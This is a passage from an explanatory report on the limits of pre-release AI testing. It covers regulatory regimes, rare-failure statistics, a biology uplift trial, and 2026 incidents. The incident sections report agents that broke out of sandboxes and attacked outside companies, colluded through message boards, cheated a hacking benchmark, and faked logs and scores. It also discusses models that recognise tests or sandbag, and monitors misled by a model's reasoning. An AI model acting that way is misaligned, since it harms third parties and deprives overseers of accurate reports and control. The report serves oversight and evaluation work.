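If a company breaks these rules, the minister can order it to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to matter much to a large developer, so the order and the bad publicity are probably stronger incentives.

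### How the requirements compare

| | What the company has to show | Who sees it | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | That it tested for systemic risks and has good reasons to consider them acceptable | The AI Office, by release day | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, restrictions or a recall |
| China | That the service's data, answers and refusals meet set pass rates | The local cyberspace office and the CAC, before a public launch | No completed filing, or removal of the service |
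| South Korea | That it assessed and reduced the risks of a very large model | The Ministry of Science and ICT | An order to correct the problem, then a small fine |
| Singapore | Nothing, though it can test an application for common problems | Whoever the company chooses | No penalty under the starter kit |
| Japan | Nothing, though it can follow the red-teaming guide | Whoever the company chooses | No penalty under the guide |

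The European and Chinese requirements are the most demanding, but a company could meet one set and still know little about whether it would meet the other. Wren's hacking tests would be central to its European report but almost irrelevant to a Chinese filing. European officials could learn something about Heron's safeguards from its refusal rates, but not what Heron could do if someone got past them.

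China has more control over when models are released, while the EU requires better evidence about dangerous abilities. European officials could combine the two by requiring the full report a month before release, which would give them time to ask questions. This would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones, and the AI Office would need enough technical staff to read the reports within that month.

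Most governments aren't close to having either system. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They recommend that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that each can interpret and check the others' results. Coordination should be easier on weapons and cyberattacks, which nearly every government wants to prevent, than on political speech, where an answer that fails a test in China may be the right one to give a user in the EU.

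## Can a test before release show that a model is safe?

A test before release can show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe in every use people will find for it. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) compares testing a model's reliability to a background check, which may turn up reasons to distrust someone, but a clean result doesn't prove that the person will behave well. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise said that its own guidelines couldn't guarantee that nobody would misuse a model.

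Tests can still support narrower claims, for example that a particular failure happens less often than a stated rate.

### Rare failures

Say testers give Wren, the invented coding assistant, 10,000 tasks that are representative of its real use, and it never deletes a file it should have kept. If Wren's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 trials, the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, because

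0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If customers used Wren a billion times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't distinguish these cases. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need three million trials without a failure. Software can run that many short coding tasks, but no company can arrange three million sessions with weapons experts.

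One reply is that developers don't rely on the model alone. A filter that catches 99% of failures would reduce 300,000 failures to 3,000, assuming the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Red teams can also look for rare failures directly and may find one in an afternoon that random testing would take months to reach, but this doesn't show how often that failure will happen in normal use.

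The severity of failures also matters. Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how much severity varies, along with the average score. They point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it works alone.

### From a benchmark to a real laboratory

Test scores can be too low when the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do, or too high when the test was easier than real life. Both problems affect the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology.

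In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

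Participants in the AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

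Models had already beaten experts on some biology benchmarks, but those scores were a poor guide to how much a novice would gain. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it.

But the trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial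 probably rules out a tripling but not a doubling.

A skilled user might have got much more out of the same models. For example, four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

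The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, so newer versions might replace a model before a similar trial of it produced results. Companies could run short studies on every model and occasional long trials to check whether the short studies are predictive.

### When hacking tests reach real companies

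Developers usually learn more from a more realistic test, but it can also do more damage. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI reported that agents in hacking tests had acted against outside organisations.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the biggest case. The company ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but these could still reach a shared internal service for installing software. Agents found weaknesses in this service and used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

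In July, agents stuck on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym began looking for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used a message board in the week from 7 July and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

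OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and getting onto the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

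OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests, which is how it found the incidents caused by a faulty internet setting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
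- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

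The third case is less reassuring than it seems, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record.

Irregular, the outside firm that built these tests, made the same kind of mistake in a test for Meta. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). When several developers use the same tester, one faulty set-up can affect all of them.

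In UK AISI's incident with Mythos 5, where the agents had internet access by design, they also began to cooperate. UK AISI reports that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that later agents reused the accounts it had created.

Better isolation would prevent many such incidents. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents, but they escaped through flaws nobody knew about, so testers also need to watch the agents as they work. Clear instructions also help. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

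Anthropic stopped its hacking tests in July after finding signs of the problem. It has since resumed testing with new rules for containment, monitoring and outside testers, and is moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

### Cheating on the test

Most of the OpenAI agents' effort went into cheating. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its answers. Anyone who relied on the scores could have concluded that the models had solved tasks they had only cheated on.

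The agents thought the scoring program would reject the cheating, so they also tried to hide it by manipulating the scorer and falsifying the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained faked outputs, although the fakes they saw were easy to spot. The agents changed some logs, but as far as the investigators could tell, they didn't change the originals from which the transcripts came. Testers who read transcripts to catch cheating should therefore keep the originals where agents can't reach them.

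The extra work was pointless, since OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct answer and most of the agents already had one. But it revealed abilities the benchmark wasn't designed to measure. OpenAI thinks the agents may have done far more by pooling their work and computing power than any of them could alone. Even a skilled tester who runs one agent at a time could underestimate what a large group can do.

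A better scorer would check how an agent found its answer as well as whether the answer was right. Testers could also make sure that every task has a legitimate solution and allow the agent to give up. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model responsible, and that training had reinforced the cheating. The company now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

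### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The testers would measure a rate of

0.1 × 2% = 0.2%,

a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they aren't representative of real use.

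A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If Wren could tell that a high hacking score would delay its release, it might answer some questions wrongly. Pistillo and Stix report that by late 2025 researchers had seen models hide their aims or abilities in controlled experiments. In most of these experiments, the researchers had given the model a goal that conflicted with what its developers wanted, but there was also preliminary evidence of this in models that had not been given such a goal.

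In 2026 Anthropic studied a case in which Mythos 5 seemed to mistake the real world for a test. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was publishing its malicious package. The researchers restarted it at different points and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

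The researchers also showed the same evidence one piece at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the original model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September it admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

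Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These figures don't measure how often models recognise tests. The newer models might never take such actions against a real company, or they might also call a real environment simulated and misbehave there.

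Researchers can examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test, but in the Mythos 5 case this gave only weak evidence. Pistillo and Stix recommend that government agencies write down the results they expect before testing a model, so that a surprisingly low score leads to an investigation. They also want agencies to repeat the tests in real but low-stakes work. If the agency keeps testing as the stakes rise, it should be harder for a model to behave well only when little is at stake.

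Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. It has added one, but expects that other gaps remain.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it checks. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter with a 99% success rate will catch 99% of the failures that matter most. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behaviour reliably.

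### The model in the test and the model in use

A test result applies to a model with the particular instructions, tools and safeguards used in the test. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in a version of the ExploitGym test that used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A developer who uses the same model with different instructions and software could therefore get very different results.

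After release, developers update their models, customers fine-tune them and other businesses connect them to new tools. These changes can make a model safer or give it new abilities. Since the biology trial, for example, specialised systems have appeared that make fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the tasks the novices' models did badly.

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only, so a rule requiring testing before release wouldn't have covered it. Testing before the first internal use would help, but the agents left their first unauthorised message during training, on 12 May. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above when they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they should pause the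 activity.

### What could make up for these limits?

Developers and regulators have four main ways to add to what a test can show:

| Approach | Limits it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Any of them, by making the assumptions explicit | It produces no new evidence by itself |
| Staged release | Rare failures, and results that don't carry over to real use | Internal use, and misuse by people outside the first group |
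| Repeat testing | Weak elicitation, and changes to the model | Test recognition and cheating, unless the tests change too |
| Incident reporting | Rare failures, unexpected behaviour and dangerous tests | Harm that has already happened, and problems nobody notices |

#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wren's developer might argue that Wren can't run a ransomware attack by itself, that its filter would block most people who asked for help with one, and that account monitoring would catch most of the rest. A critic could then identify the weakest step. If the filter had failed a recent red-team exercise, the developer would have to show that the other two steps were enough.

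Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, by Bowman and colleagues, comes close to a safety case. The report also specifies which future models its argument covers, as METR (2025) notes in its review, so readers can tell when Anthropic needs a new argument.

A safety case can still miss evidence that its authors don't have. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a similar report on Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed in March. At the time, neither knew about the January incident with an early version of the model. Anthropic discovered the incident in August.

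#### Staged release and repeat testing

A staged release gives a developer far more evidence than most tests can. Suppose vetted customers use Wren 10 million times. A failure that happens 3 times in 10,000 would occur about 3,000 times, and a monitor that caught only 1% of these would still flag 30. If a reliable monitor found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 10 million for that kind of use. But vetted businesses are unlikely to try what a criminal would, so few or no detected failures in the first month would be weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

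The developer should test Wren again after each major update and whenever someone finds a better way to bring out its abilities. For a model with published weights, most of this testing has to happen before release.

#### Incident reporting

The summer's disclosures are good evidence that incident reporting works. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found its first three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it initially reached hadn't noticed anything, and might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

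According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate what led the models to misbehave in the most serious ones. Ideally, METR says, independent researchers would do the work or at least review it. The Princeton University researchers recommend learning from aviation, where staff can report problems anonymously in a standard format. An anonymous system could also reveal near misses that a company would rather not publish under its own name.

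Reports have to arrive quickly to be of much use to victims. OpenAI's models got into Australian government sites in June, during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company discovered this in August but didn't tell the authorities until September, and then through a general email address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*).
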